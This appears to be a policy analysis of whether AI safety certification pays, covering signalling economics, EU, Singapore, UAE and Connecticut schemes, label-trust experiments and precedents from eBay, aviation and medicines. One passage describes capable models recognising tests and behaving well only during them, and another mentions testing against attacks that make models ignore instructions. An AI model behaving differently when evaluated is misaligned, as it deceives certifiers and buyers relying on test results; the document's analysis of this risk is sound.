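The certificate works only if it costs a safe supplier no more than 20, its profit before certification, and an unsafe supplier more than 60, the difference between the two prices. If it cost every supplier 15, they would all buy it, and hospitals couldn't use it to tell which suppliers were safe.

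The certifier can make some mistakes without driving safe suppliers out of the market. If it wrongly passes one unsafe system in five, 50 safe and 10 unsafe systems will have certificates, and their average value will be 90. That just covers a safe supplier's costs, so safe suppliers will leave if the certifier passes a larger share of unsafe systems.

Certification can also waste money. If 70 out of 100 suppliers were safe, the average system would be worth 82, and safe suppliers would stay in the market without certificates, earning 2 each. They would still want certificates, because a certified system would sell for 100, leaving them 10 after paying for the certificate. Together they would spend 700 on certification, and the same systems would reach the same number of hospitals as they would without it. A government should therefore look for evidence that buyers are avoiding good systems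 before assuming that certification will create value.

The example suggests four conditions for a useful certificate:

- The standard measures what makes a system safe, so that an unsafe supplier cannot pass cheaply.
- The certifier does not profit from being lenient.
- Buyers care enough about safety to pay for it.
- Liability, insurance or purchasing rules give buyers and suppliers a financial reason to take the certificate seriously.

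### What the test has to measure

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. Auditors check whether the organisation has made someone responsible for AI risks, assesses those risks, keeps records and corrects mistakes. A hospital that buys dosing software from a certified company knows that the company has a procedure for finding wrong doses, but not how often the software recommends them.

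Papakonstantinou and colleagues rated ten laws, standards and tools. They considered ISO/IEC 42001 strong on independent checking and on covering a system's whole life, but gave it the lowest rating for measuring real-world impact and for helping buyers choose. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss mark for consumers, got the top rating for helping buyers choose. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, but they illustrate the difference between auditing a company and testing its product.

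That difference has had serious consequences in medicine. From 1997 the German certifier TÜV Rheinland audited the quality system of PIP, a French company that made breast implants. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the cheap industrial silicone they were putting into many of the implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

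A model that can recognise a test can behave well during it, even without advance notice. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that the most capable models are getting better at recognising tests, and they cite the evaluation group METR's view that testing a model's abilities before release is no longer enough. In the hospital example, if 30% of unsafe models recognised the test and behaved well, the certifier would pass more than its limit of one in five unsafe models, even if it caught all the others. The problem mainly affects powerful general-purpose models. Software that only marks fractures on X-rays cannot detect that it is being tested, so certification is more promising for such narrow products.

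A certificate can also remain valid after the supplier replaces the version that the certifier tested. Under the EU's AI Act, certificates from outside assessors last up to five years for AI built into products and four years for other high-risk systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*. A supplier that changed its underlying model every four months would release 12 versions in four years. The law requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but exempts changes to a system that keeps learning if the supplier planned and documented them at the first assessment. How well the certificate matches the product therefore depends on what assessors count as substantial.

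Strict rules about new versions can also discourage suppliers from improving old products, even when the improvement would make them safer. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary of the 2026 amendments by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that suppliers can keep selling an older type of high-risk system without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design stays the same. A significant change makes all of the requirements apply, including the assessment.

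Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to examine systems in use and check whether they do good as well as avoid harm. They would award certificates at several levels, as the green building scheme LEED does, and require stronger evidence of benefit at the higher ones. Evidence of benefit matters because a harmless triage program that helps nobody is a bad purchase. But they also want buyers to be able to compare results across products, which conflicts with examining systems in use. The more a certificate reflects how one hospital's nurses and patients use a system, the less useful it is to a hospital with different staff and patients. A general certificate followed by a short local test would reduce this conflict.

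### Who does the certifying

A supplier that pays for its own certification would rather hire a certifier who will pass it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that industry can capture certifiers, and they recommend independent oversight, disclosure of conflicts of interest and regular checks on whether different certifiers reach the same verdict.

The EU often doesn't require an outside certifier. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, suppliers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, assess their own systems. The main exception is biometric systems such as face recognition, whose suppliers must use an outside assessor (a "notified body" in EU law) unless they have fully applied recognised standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that already applies to the product.

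A supplier's own declaration can still signal safety if lying is expensive enough. Suppose self-assessment costs every supplier 10. In the hospital example, an unsafe supplier that falsely declares its system safe would earn 100 − 30 − 10 = 60, instead of the 10 it earns honestly. An expected fine of more than 50 would deter it. If the authorities catch one false declaration in ten, the fine must exceed 500, or five times the price of the system. The AI Act allows fines that large, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the rules on high-risk systems. But nobody knows how often the authorities will catch offenders, because these rules do not apply yet. The amendments postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

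Singapore has concentrated on the quality of its testers. Its AI Verify framework sets out 11 principles for testing AI, which the government has matched to ISO/IEC 42001 and to American and G7 guidance, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly*. A company can use the framework to test its own system, but passing does not earn it a safety certificate. The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVF Sandbox Overview* describes a pilot that began in February 2025, in which officials paired 17 organisations that use AI with 16 specialist testers. A permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed that July.

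In May 2026 Singapore announced a programme to accredit firms that test AI systems, due to launch by the third quarter of the year. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) calls it the first of its kind in Asia. The Edge Singapore reports that assessors will look at each firm's technical skill, finances and readiness, and check that it can do what it promises. This makes it easier for buyers to find a competent tester, but even competent testers will still have an incentive to please the supplier who pays them.

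The United Arab Emirates (UAE) gives a national certification mark to AI systems that pass tests at a new laboratory. Its Cyber Security Council set up the National AI Test and Validation Lab in May 2026 with the American network company Cisco and the local firm Open Innovation AI. Open Innovation AI (2026) announced that the laboratory would check for leaks of private data, tampering with models, and attacks that trick a model into ignoring its instructions. It also tests how safely AI agents use other software.

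The partners want the laboratory to analyse tens of thousands of agents a year. At 36,500 a year, it would analyse 100 a day, which is possible only if software does most of the work. Automation keeps the price down and makes repeat testing practical, but suppliers can learn to pass predictable tests without making their products safer. The laboratory's independence also deserves scrutiny because, although the council governs it, Cisco and Open Innovation AI supply the testing tools and sell AI infrastructure and security products to the kinds of organisation it serves.

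Connecticut's governor signed a law on 2 June 2026 that sets up a voluntary pilot for verifying AI models from October 2027 to March 2031, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026). The law, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), lets the state approve up to five private bodies as verifiers. Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and its own way of measuring it, so a developer might choose whichever verifier is easiest to satisfy.

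The act limits this danger by letting the state withdraw its approval of a verifier. It can do so if a verified model causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent, because of a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. Verifiers must also have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, its purpose or the setting in which people use it. This protects against outdated certificates better than a fixed expiry date would, as long as developers report their changes.

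### Buyers, courts and insurers

A reliable certificate has little effect if buyers choose on price and convenience. Papakonstantinou and colleagues consider this perhaps the most practical objection to their proposal. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that governments and businesses will tend to buy more cautiously than consumers, who often cannot judge a product and do not bear all the harm it causes. Even people who want to avoid bad systems need help identifying them. In a simulated market, Erlei, Cau and colleagues found that partial information about quality helped participants choose better systems (*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, 2026).

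The hospital example assumes that the hospital bears all the harm an unsafe system causes, which makes that system worth 60 less to it than a safe one. If patients bear half of this harm and cannot sue, the hospital will pay only 30 more for a certified system. Making and certifying a safe system costs 90, while making an unsafe one costs 30. A supplier that could make either would earn 100 − 90 = 10 from the safe system and 70 − 30 = 40 from the unsafe one, so it would choose the unsafe one.

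Making the hospital pay for all the harm restores the price difference of 60, but the supplier then earns 10 either way. The supplier would have a reason to switch to safe systems only if certification cost less than 10, so liability and cheap testing work best together.

Connecticut's pilot gives certification a limited role in court. If someone sues a developer over an injury or damaged property, the developer can offer its verification as evidence, as long as the case concerns a risk that the state approved the verifier to assess. The developer cannot use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. This is a sensible compromise, since full immunity would encourage developers to choose lenient verifiers. But the benefit may be too small to persuade many developers to join, because a jury can ignore the evidence.

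A large customer can make a certificate more valuable by requiring it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite SOC 2, an American standard for auditing how service companies protect customers' data. No law required it, but so many businesses began asking their suppliers for a SOC 2 report that it became hard to sell to them without one. South Korea applies the same idea by requiring state bodies to give preference to certified high-impact AI. But purchasing staff may check only that a supplier has the document, which could lead suppliers to look for the cheapest auditor who can provide it.

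A supplier can also signal safety by offering a guarantee. Suppose it promises to pay 100 if its system fails badly, which happens with 5% of safe systems and 70% of unsafe ones. On average the promise costs a safe supplier 5 and an unsafe one 70, which is enough to discourage unsafe suppliers from making it. This requires no certifier, but the hospital has to trust that the supplier will still be able to pay if the system fails.

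If an insurer backs a promise of safety, it needs its own way to tell safe systems from unsafe ones. In the 1890s, faulty wiring was burning down buildings that American fire insurers had covered, so they supported a new testing laboratory, now called Underwriters Laboratories. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, is trying something similar. In 2025 it published AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and linked insurance to it.

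Insurers have a better incentive than most certifiers, because they lose money if they insure a dangerous product. CNAS wants governments to support AI insurance for this reason. However, insurers set prices from past losses, and AI has a short record. If thousands of hospitals use the same model, one fault could lead all of them to claim at once, which is hard to insure. Some insurers are avoiding the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Such exclusions may increase demand for separate AI insurance, and for the tests insurers would require.

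### Who gets the premium

Even a certificate that meets all four conditions may not enrich the country that issues it. The country could benefit if its companies charge more for certified products, its laboratories sell tests, or its exporters enter foreign markets more easily.

The maker of a certified product receives the higher price. If foreign companies make 40 of the 50 safe systems in the hospital example, they earn 400 of the 500 in profit. World Trade Organization rules require members to give foreign suppliers access to certification on equal terms, so a government cannot simply reserve its mark for local firms. If a middle power's hospitals mostly buy American AI, a successful national certificate might mainly raise the income of American companies.

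Certification, like other compliance costs, burdens small firms most. A supplier with 10,000 customers can recover a €300,000 certification cost by charging each of them €30 more, while a start-up with 50 customers would have to charge each €6,000 more. Subsidies for small firms, which South Korea offers, reduce this disadvantage but use up some of the money certification was meant to bring in.

Certification may still leave the country better off when foreign suppliers earn the premium. In a real market, hospitals would probably keep part of the gain from buying safe systems with confidence, and their patients would suffer fewer injuries. These are good reasons to certify AI, but they are separate from the promise that certification will build a national industry.

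### Selling tests

A country can earn money by testing AI systems even if it builds none. The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) lists growing a viable market for AI assurance among the aims of Singapore's scheme. A small country with respected engineers and honest courts could specialise in testing, much as some specialise in arbitration.

If one laboratory were the only trusted certifier in the hospital example, it could charge up to 20 and take everything that safe suppliers gain from certification. The country might then earn more from testing than from selling AI. In practice, a high fee would attract competitors. Many tests need only a computer and access to the model, so a supplier in Seoul could hire a tester in London.

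Foreign companies can also compete in Singapore's own testing market. The global accounting firms EY and PwC and the British tester Advai were among those that expressed early interest in Singapore's accreditation programme. Their local staff would still earn wages and pay tax in Singapore, but part of the profit would go abroad. The sandbox had tested about 30 AI applications by May 2026, which is a respectable start for a new service but far from a major export industry.

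A country that earns fees from foreign suppliers may be tempted to lower its standards, especially if the people at risk live elsewhere. Shipping has had this problem for decades because some owners register their vessels in countries with weak inspections. Lenient testing could destroy a country's testing industry, which depends on its reputation, but an individual laboratory may make a good profit before buyers find out.

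### Getting into foreign markets

In *From regulation to innovation*, Gervais Ducouret and Iranfar (2025) tell companies that their compliance records are becoming a "passport to global buyers". Iranfar works for the certification company CertX, which would benefit if this were true. One of their examples is Mercedes-Benz, which worked with German regulators early on and won approval for a system that drives a car by itself at up to 95 km/h. The approval was valuable because German law required it, and a voluntary certificate from another country would not have allowed the system to be used on the autobahn.

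Access to foreign markets depends on mutual recognition, which means that countries accept each other's test results or certificates. Suppose a company wants to sell in five countries, certification costs €400,000, and each country would bring in a profit of €300,000 before certification costs. With mutual recognition, the company pays for certification once and makes €1.1 million. Without it, the company may have to pay in every country, for a total of €2 million, and would then lose €500,000.

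Under the European Commission's *Article 39*, a certifier outside the EU can do the work of a notified body only if its country has an agreement with the EU and the certifier meets equivalent requirements. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* reproduces the recital behind this rule, which supports mutual recognition wherever the certifier is based, in line with the EU's trade commitments. But a recital explains a law's purpose and does not give a Canadian or Singaporean laboratory the right to certify products for Europe. Even if Canada designs an excellent certificate, it may still have to negotiate with the EU before the certificate gives access to the European market.

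Such agreements can also fail for reasons unrelated to safety. In May 2021 the EU stopped recognising Swiss certificates for medical devices under its new rules, after wider talks with Switzerland broke down. Swiss manufacturers had to appoint representatives in the EU and change their labels, although their products were as safe as before. British certifiers lost their status as EU notified bodies at the start of 2021, because the post-Brexit trade deal did not include mutual recognition of their work.

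Governments have good reason to be careful about whose certificates they accept. If five countries recognise one another's certificates, a supplier with an unsafe product needs only one lax certifier to reach all five markets. Buyers may then stop trusting the other four countries' certificates. Mutual recognition therefore requires countries to inspect one another's certifiers and agree on what those certifiers measure.

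Common test methods would make this easier. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes the country's proposal for an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI, meant to give different testers comparable results from the same system. Countries could then accept one another's measurements even if they disagreed about how much risk to tolerate. On a smaller scale, Connecticut's consumer protection department must recommend by the end of 2028 how the state could recognise verification from other states.

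Recognition of certificates will help many exporters to Europe less than its supporters expect. A Canadian company that sells hiring software can itself declare that it meets the EU's requirements, so it has no outside certificate for the EU to recognise. Recognition helps most with products that need an outside assessor, such as many medical devices and some biometric systems.

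## Does certification pay? The evidence

A company earns nothing extra from a certificate that foreign governments recognise unless buyers respond to it. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments on whether labels make people trust AI systems more. Most participants judged imaginary products, and few had any money at stake. Older certificates, such as those for online shops and airliners, provide better evidence about behaviour but less evidence about AI.

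### Labels and trust

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments comparing people who saw a label with people who did not. The first had 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages. Most lived in Germany, and their average age was 28. They imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Half saw a certification label and an explanation of it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the label raised their intention to use such systems by 1.1 points and their belief that MyJob was competent by almost as much.

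The second experiment had 232 participants and added a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The plain label raised intention by 2.2 points and the detailed one by 2.5. But the plain label had half the effect in the first experiment, which used the same scenario and questions. Because the results differ so much between two similar samples, neither is a good estimate of the effect on the public.

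The third experiment is the most reliable, because its 846 participants resembled the British population in age, sex and ethnicity. Those who saw the detailed label rated their intention to use the system at 4.04 on average, compared with 3.40 for those who did not. The 0.64-point difference is about 0.43 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary), which psychologists would call a small to medium effect. The label had about the same effect for music recommendations as for job applications.

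Everyone in the third experiment then rated another system, which the researchers described as uncertified. People who had just seen a certified system rated their intention to use the uncertified one at 3.03, compared with 3.32 among people who had not. A certified supplier may therefore gain partly at its competitors' expense. If so, adding up certified firms' gains would overstate the benefit to the industry. Uncertified competitors could lose less in a real shop, where nothing on their products draws attention to the missing certificate.

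*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), an earlier survey of 302 Swiss adults, found similar results. Participants rated AI systems from 0 to 100 before and after learning that the systems had earned an existing mark, the Digital Trust Label.

| Rating | Before the label | After the label | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes (such as medical diagnosis) | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
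| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes (such as route planning) | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | 4.6 |

The gains were between 0.27 and 0.51 standard deviations, but the survey had no control group. The same people rated a system, read about the label, said how important its criteria were and then rated the system again. Some participants probably guessed what the researchers were looking for and raised their ratings. De Almeida's experiments reduce this problem by using separate groups, although a participant who sees a prominent label can still guess its purpose.

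The label did not remove people's doubts either. They trusted a labelled high-stakes system less than an unlabelled low-stakes one, and only 55% agreed that the label dealt with their concerns. The label covers security, data protection, reliability of service and fair treatment, but not how often the AI is right. One of Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees wanted to know whether a system gave correct answers 99% of the time or only 80%.

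### Experiments that found no effect

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) expected seals to raise trust in AI systems. They registered their plan for *In seal we trust?* in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards. Seals generally had no effect on trust, but trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals that promised verification of the system, although they understood these least.

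Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, came closer to measuring behaviour. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser at an online bank should invest. One group had an AI adviser with no certificate. A second had an AI adviser certified by TÜV, which Germans know from car inspections. A third had an AI adviser that engineers had mathematically proved to work correctly, and a fourth had a certified human adviser.

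| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no certificate | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither certification nor proof made a statistically significant difference to trust or to the sum invested. Tausch and colleagues point out that the verified system had a higher median, but chance could easily have produced it. The experiment does not rule out a useful effect either, because individual answers varied so much that the results fit a true difference between the verified and the uncertified AI of anywhere from about −€3,000 to +€12,000.

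Participants later learned that their adviser had earned 10% a year for five years or had lost 3% a year. This changed their trust by more than a standard deviation, even though the researchers had told them that market conditions were partly responsible. A supplier may therefore have little need for a certificate if its product does well for a while, and a certificate may not protect it if the product fails.

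### Why the results differ

The experiments may disagree partly because they explained certification differently. De Almeida's participants read that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI, while those in the robo-adviser experiment read that the TÜV certificate "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly." The second description is more accurate for most process certificates. If an accurate description removes the effect of certification, suppliers have a reason to keep it vague.

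*How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) found that the choice of certifying organisation affected perceived trustworthiness more than any other feature of a certificate, and that self-certification did almost nothing to raise it. This is a problem for European suppliers who will assess their own hiring software. For high-risk uses, people also preferred a certificate for the AI application itself to one for the company's management system, which is a drawback for ISO/IEC 42001 because it certifies management systems.

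Professionals may judge differently. For *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues interviewed 16 people, mostly software developers and engineers, about labels that rated a model's accuracy and energy use. The interviewees liked the labels because they made choosing a model quicker, but were divided on whether the supplier or an outside body should issue them. The sample was small and included some people who had worked with the researchers, so it does not represent corporate buyers. Still, the interviews suggest that buyers who can check a claim may care less about who made it.

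Fischer and colleagues also describe a theory that labels help most with systems that people already find moderately trustworthy. The Swiss results fit it loosely, since the low-stakes systems started with higher scores and gained less, but that could also be because a score of 72 out of 100 has less room to rise than a score of 53. Some people also distrust seals in general. *Why So Skeptical?*, an online experiment with 757 participants, found that people who are sceptical of a website's seal trust the provider less and feel less protected, so a seal could do harm with these customers.

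### When people bid real money

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants could pay for a label. 610 people on an online work platform chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and an AI-personalised basket worth 35. Fifty coins equalled one dollar. Personalisation required their data, and if the data leaked, a seller's pricing algorithm would use it to charge them 30 coins more. Before a second round, they could bid for a label that would remove the risk of a leak.

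The researchers designed the auction so that people did best by bidding what the label was worth to them. A computer drew a price between 0 and 30 coins, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at the drawn price. Bidding less than the label was worth could lose someone a label they wanted without lowering the price, and bidding more could make them overpay.

Participants who cared only about money had no reason to bid more than 15 coins, because the standard basket was always available and was worth only 15 coins less than the other. Yet people who had used the AI in the first round bid 17.7 on average, and the rest bid 13.6. When participants knew that the risk of a leak was 30%, the expected loss was 0.3 × 30 = 9 coins, but AI users bid 17.3, almost twice as much.

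The researchers conclude that people will pay generously for certainty. But bids could range from 0 to 30, so random bids would also have averaged 15. Bids were about as high when the extra charge came from a lottery unrelated to data, so they seem to reflect a wish to avoid an unpredictable bill more than a demand for privacy.

People's response to an actual leak is more persuasive. They raised their bids for privacy by about 3 to 4 coins, while people who had only lost the lottery barely changed theirs. The sums were still tiny (17.7 coins is 35 cents), and the label was perfect, which no real certificate is.

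The experiment also suggests that publishing the size of a risk may reassure some people, and so encourage adoption, without any certificate. When participants knew only that the chance of a leak was between 10% and 50%, just 34% of those who had to share their age, sex and income used the AI, compared with 56% of those who faced the lottery. When they knew that the chance was 30%, about half of each group used it.

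More information does not always lead to more use, however. In Erlei and colleagues' simulated market, participants who saw only each AI system's accuracy chose well enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. But they handed no more decisions to AI than participants who were told nothing about the systems. Even with full information, participants gave only 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, which cost them about a fifth of what they could have earned. On this evidence, a certificate would help by moving customers from bad suppliers to good ones, but it would add few customers overall and so would not bring the faster adoption that governments hope for.

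### From intentions to prices

Intending to use a product is far from paying more for it, first because people don't always do what they intend. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, reviewed 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. A change of 0.66 standard deviations in intention produced a change of only 0.36 in behaviour. At the same rate, the 0.43 change in intention in de Almeida's largest experiment would produce a change of about 0.23 in behaviour.

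People also overstate what they would pay. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy et al., 2005) compared what people said they would pay with what they actually paid, and found that the stated amount was typically 35% higher. The main label experiments did not ask about price, so a participant could prefer the certified system without giving anything up for it.

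In the MyJob scenario, the customer is the employer, not the participant. Applicants use the software because they want the job. The employer would pay more for a certified version only if the certificate attracted better applicants or reduced the risk of a lawsuit. Much AI reaches people this way, through a bank, school or hospital that has already chosen it, so experiments with consumers provide little evidence of what those buyers will pay.

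Suppose a company has 1,000 customers who each pay £4,000 a year, of which £1,000 is profit, and certification costs £200,000 a year. The company recovers the cost if it can raise its price by £200 (5%) without losing customers. If it cannot raise the price, it needs 200 more customers (20%). A half-point increase in trust on a seven-point scale could be enough to achieve either of these, or could have no effect on prices or sales.

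### What certificates have done in other markets

Sifat and Alam, in *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do*, summarise research by Hui, Jin and Liu on eBay's badge for top-rated sellers. The badge had depended heavily on buyers' reviews, so a courier's strike could count against a seller. eBay switched to measures that sellers controlled better, such as whether they sent goods on time. Sellers, especially those close to the cut-off for the badge, improved on these measures, and some did just enough to stay above the cut-off.

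Buyers were more likely to buy from badged sellers, and to return to eBay within six months, in categories where the new measures matched what buyers reported. Fewer than 1% of buyers looked at the detailed ratings on sellers' profiles, so the badge was the only quality information that most of them used. The badge also moved sales towards large sellers in some categories. Sifat and Alam report that the researchers suggested eBay certify individual listings, so that a small seller would not need a long sales history.

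In *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Resnick and colleagues (2006) had an established dealer sell matched lots of vintage postcards under the dealer's usual name and under new names. Buyers paid about 8% more for lots sold under the usual name. The premium was for a reputation built over years of sales, not for a certificate.

A grade can also raise revenue when every business has to display one. Los Angeles County made restaurants put hygiene grades in their windows from 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that revenue rose by about 6% at restaurants with an A. It also found fewer hospital admissions for food poisoning, but Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) later attributed that fall to an unrelated salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier figures. The grades may have raised restaurants' revenue without making customers safer.

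Privacy seals are a worse example. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2011) checked websites against an automated service that looked for spam and malicious software. Of the sites with a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. TRUSTe checked applicants lightly, and dubious sites had more to gain from looking respectable. Sites with a seal from a stricter competitor, BBBOnline, were slightly safer than average. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised. Even if TRUSTe's seal had raised trust in every laboratory test, it could still have led people to worse websites.

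Firms that obtain ISO 9001, the standard for managing quality, tend to prosper. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 certified companies in California with similar uncertified ones, and found that sales and employment grew faster at the certified companies. *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (Terlaak and King, 2006) found that certified American factories grew faster, especially where buyers had difficulty judging suppliers, as one would expect if the certificate signals quality to buyers. But a factory often gets certified because a large customer asks it to, and that customer's orders might explain the growth.

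There is less evidence on ISO 27001, the information security standard, which is closer to the AI standard. *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance* (Hsu, Wang and Lu, 2016) found no clear financial benefit. *Information Security and Value Creation* (Podrecca and colleagues, 2022) found higher profitability and productivity among listed American companies. Until someone explains the difference, an AI company should not assume a particular return from such a certificate in its business plan.

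Singapore has labelled the cybersecurity of connected devices, such as cameras and door locks, since 2020. The scheme has four levels. The lowest requires makers to avoid shared default passwords and provide updates, and the highest requires an approved laboratory to test the device by attacking it. Wi-Fi routers must have at least the lowest level to be sold in Singapore, so the number of labelled routers doesn't measure demand for security. Finland, Germany and South Korea have agreed to recognise the labels, which saves exporters the cost of repeated tests, so a maker can profit from a label even if shoppers pay no more for it.

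### Aviation and medicines

In an article on trust infrastructure for AI, Vinh Nguyen argues that the United States turned aviation safety into a commercial advantage. The early history supports part of this. In the 1920s, American aviation leaders asked for federal regulation because crashes were frightening away passengers and investors. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 had the government license pilots and certify aircraft. U.S. airlines carried about 6,000 passengers that year and about 173,000 in 1929.

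Safety rules were only one cause of this growth. Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic made flying fashionable, and airlines depended largely on mail contracts. The industry's request for regulation is better evidence than the passenger figures, because companies rarely ask for rules they expect to cost them money.

It is harder to show that safety gave the United States an advantage over other countries. Britain's de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people, and the fleet stayed on the ground while de Havilland redesigned the plane. Boeing's 707 began carrying passengers in 1958 and far outsold the Comet. Britain lost its lead because of an unsafe design, but that design had been certified too. The 707 was also larger and faster, and it shared development costs with a tanker for the US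 Air Force.

Certification gives neither Boeing nor Airbus, today's two largest manufacturers, a lasting advantage, since both need approval from American and European regulators. Airbus has delivered more airliners every year since 2019. The grounding of the 737 MAX that year cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) found that an airline's shares fell after crashes that were its own fault but not after other crashes. Aviation therefore provides good evidence that safety failures are expensive, but much weaker evidence that a certificate earns a premium.

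Medicines are a better test of whether regulation can create confidence in a market where buyers cannot judge quality. In 1962, after thalidomide injured thousands of babies abroad, Congress required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked. A review of about 3,400 products approved since 1938 then found that more than 1,000 had no proven benefit. Before the review, doctors could not easily tell these drugs from the rest, and honest manufacturers had to compete with them.

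Yet Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs each year fell by more than half after 1962, and concluded that the rules had harmed patients more than they helped. Critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and had also occurred in other countries. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, found that the research productivity of small American drug companies collapsed, while larger ones made up for higher costs with sales gained from weaker competitors. Strict approval thus helped some companies commercially, partly by removing their competitors.

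Companies cannot sell an airliner without certification or a medicine without approval, so passing earns them permission to sell. Most AI certificates are voluntary, and a supplier can sell without one, which weakens Nguyen's comparison. The histories of the two industries are better evidence for mandatory safety rules than for what a voluntary certificate would earn.

### The size of the British assurance industry

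British ministers often point to the assurance industry as evidence that safety pays. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) repeats DSIT's figures of 524 firms and £1.01 billion of value added in 2024, and adds an estimate of about 12,500 jobs. According to the roadmap, value added could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed." DSIT's earlier projection was £6.53 billion.

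The two projections rest on different assumptions. Frontier Economics, which did the research for the government, explains in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* that the market would reach £6.53 billion if it kept growing at about its recent rate, even with many obstacles still in place. That requires growth of about 18.5% a year from 2024, while reaching £18.8 billion requires about 30% a year for 11 years. Almost two thirds of the larger figure depends on changes that have yet to happen, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a forecast.

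Frontier Economics also lists four problems that hold the market back: customers cannot judge the quality of assurance, some of its benefits go to people who do not pay for it, nobody knows how the AI market will develop, and firms wait for one another to act. A certificate for assessors might solve the first problem but would do little about the second.

Even an accurate figure for the size of the assurance industry would not measure what certification earns for the companies that buy it. Suppose a software company has sales of £1 million and buys £400,000 of supplies, so its value added is £600,000. If it then spends £100,000 on assurance and its sales stay the same, its value added falls to £500,000, while that of the assurance firm and its suppliers rises by £100,000 in total. The assurance industry has grown, but total value added across the economy is unchanged, and the software company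 is £100,000 worse off. Certification pays for the company only if the resulting higher prices, extra sales, cheaper insurance or fewer accidents are together worth more than £100,000 to it.

Much of the £1.01 billion does not come from certification. The UK government says that independent assessors make up a relatively small part of the market, which also includes companies that sell tools for organisations to check their own systems. It also says the quality of what the market supplies is unclear. None of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from a body accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measurements that could cause harm. Selling such tools would add to national income while making AI less safe.

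The government chose to start with the people who assess AI. It considered certifying their methods and accrediting their firms, but thought the market too young for either, partly because a certificate might imply agreement on methods that experts still dispute. The roadmap did not cover certifying AI products. The government planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, set out the skills that assessors need and work towards professional certification. It also planned an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with the first applications due in spring 2026.

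These are sensible preparations, and a buyer who can recognise a competent assessor will find any later certificate more useful. But finishing them would show only that Britain had better-qualified assessors. To learn whether certification pays, the government would have to collect figures on companies' prices, sales, insurance costs and accidents, and compare certified companies with similar uncertified ones.

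### How strong the findings are

The grades below reflect whether researchers observed real behaviour, whether they could separate the certificate's effect from other causes, and whether different studies agree.

| Finding | Strength | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers improve what a certificate measures | Strong for online selling | eBay's records cover real sellers before and after a change in the rules |
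| A label raises stated trust in AI | Moderate | One large representative experiment found it, but two other studies found no general effect |
| The issuer's reputation matters | Moderate | Two studies of AI certificates agree, though both measured opinions |
| A lax certificate attracts bad suppliers | Moderate | Edelman measured actual harm, but in a single market |
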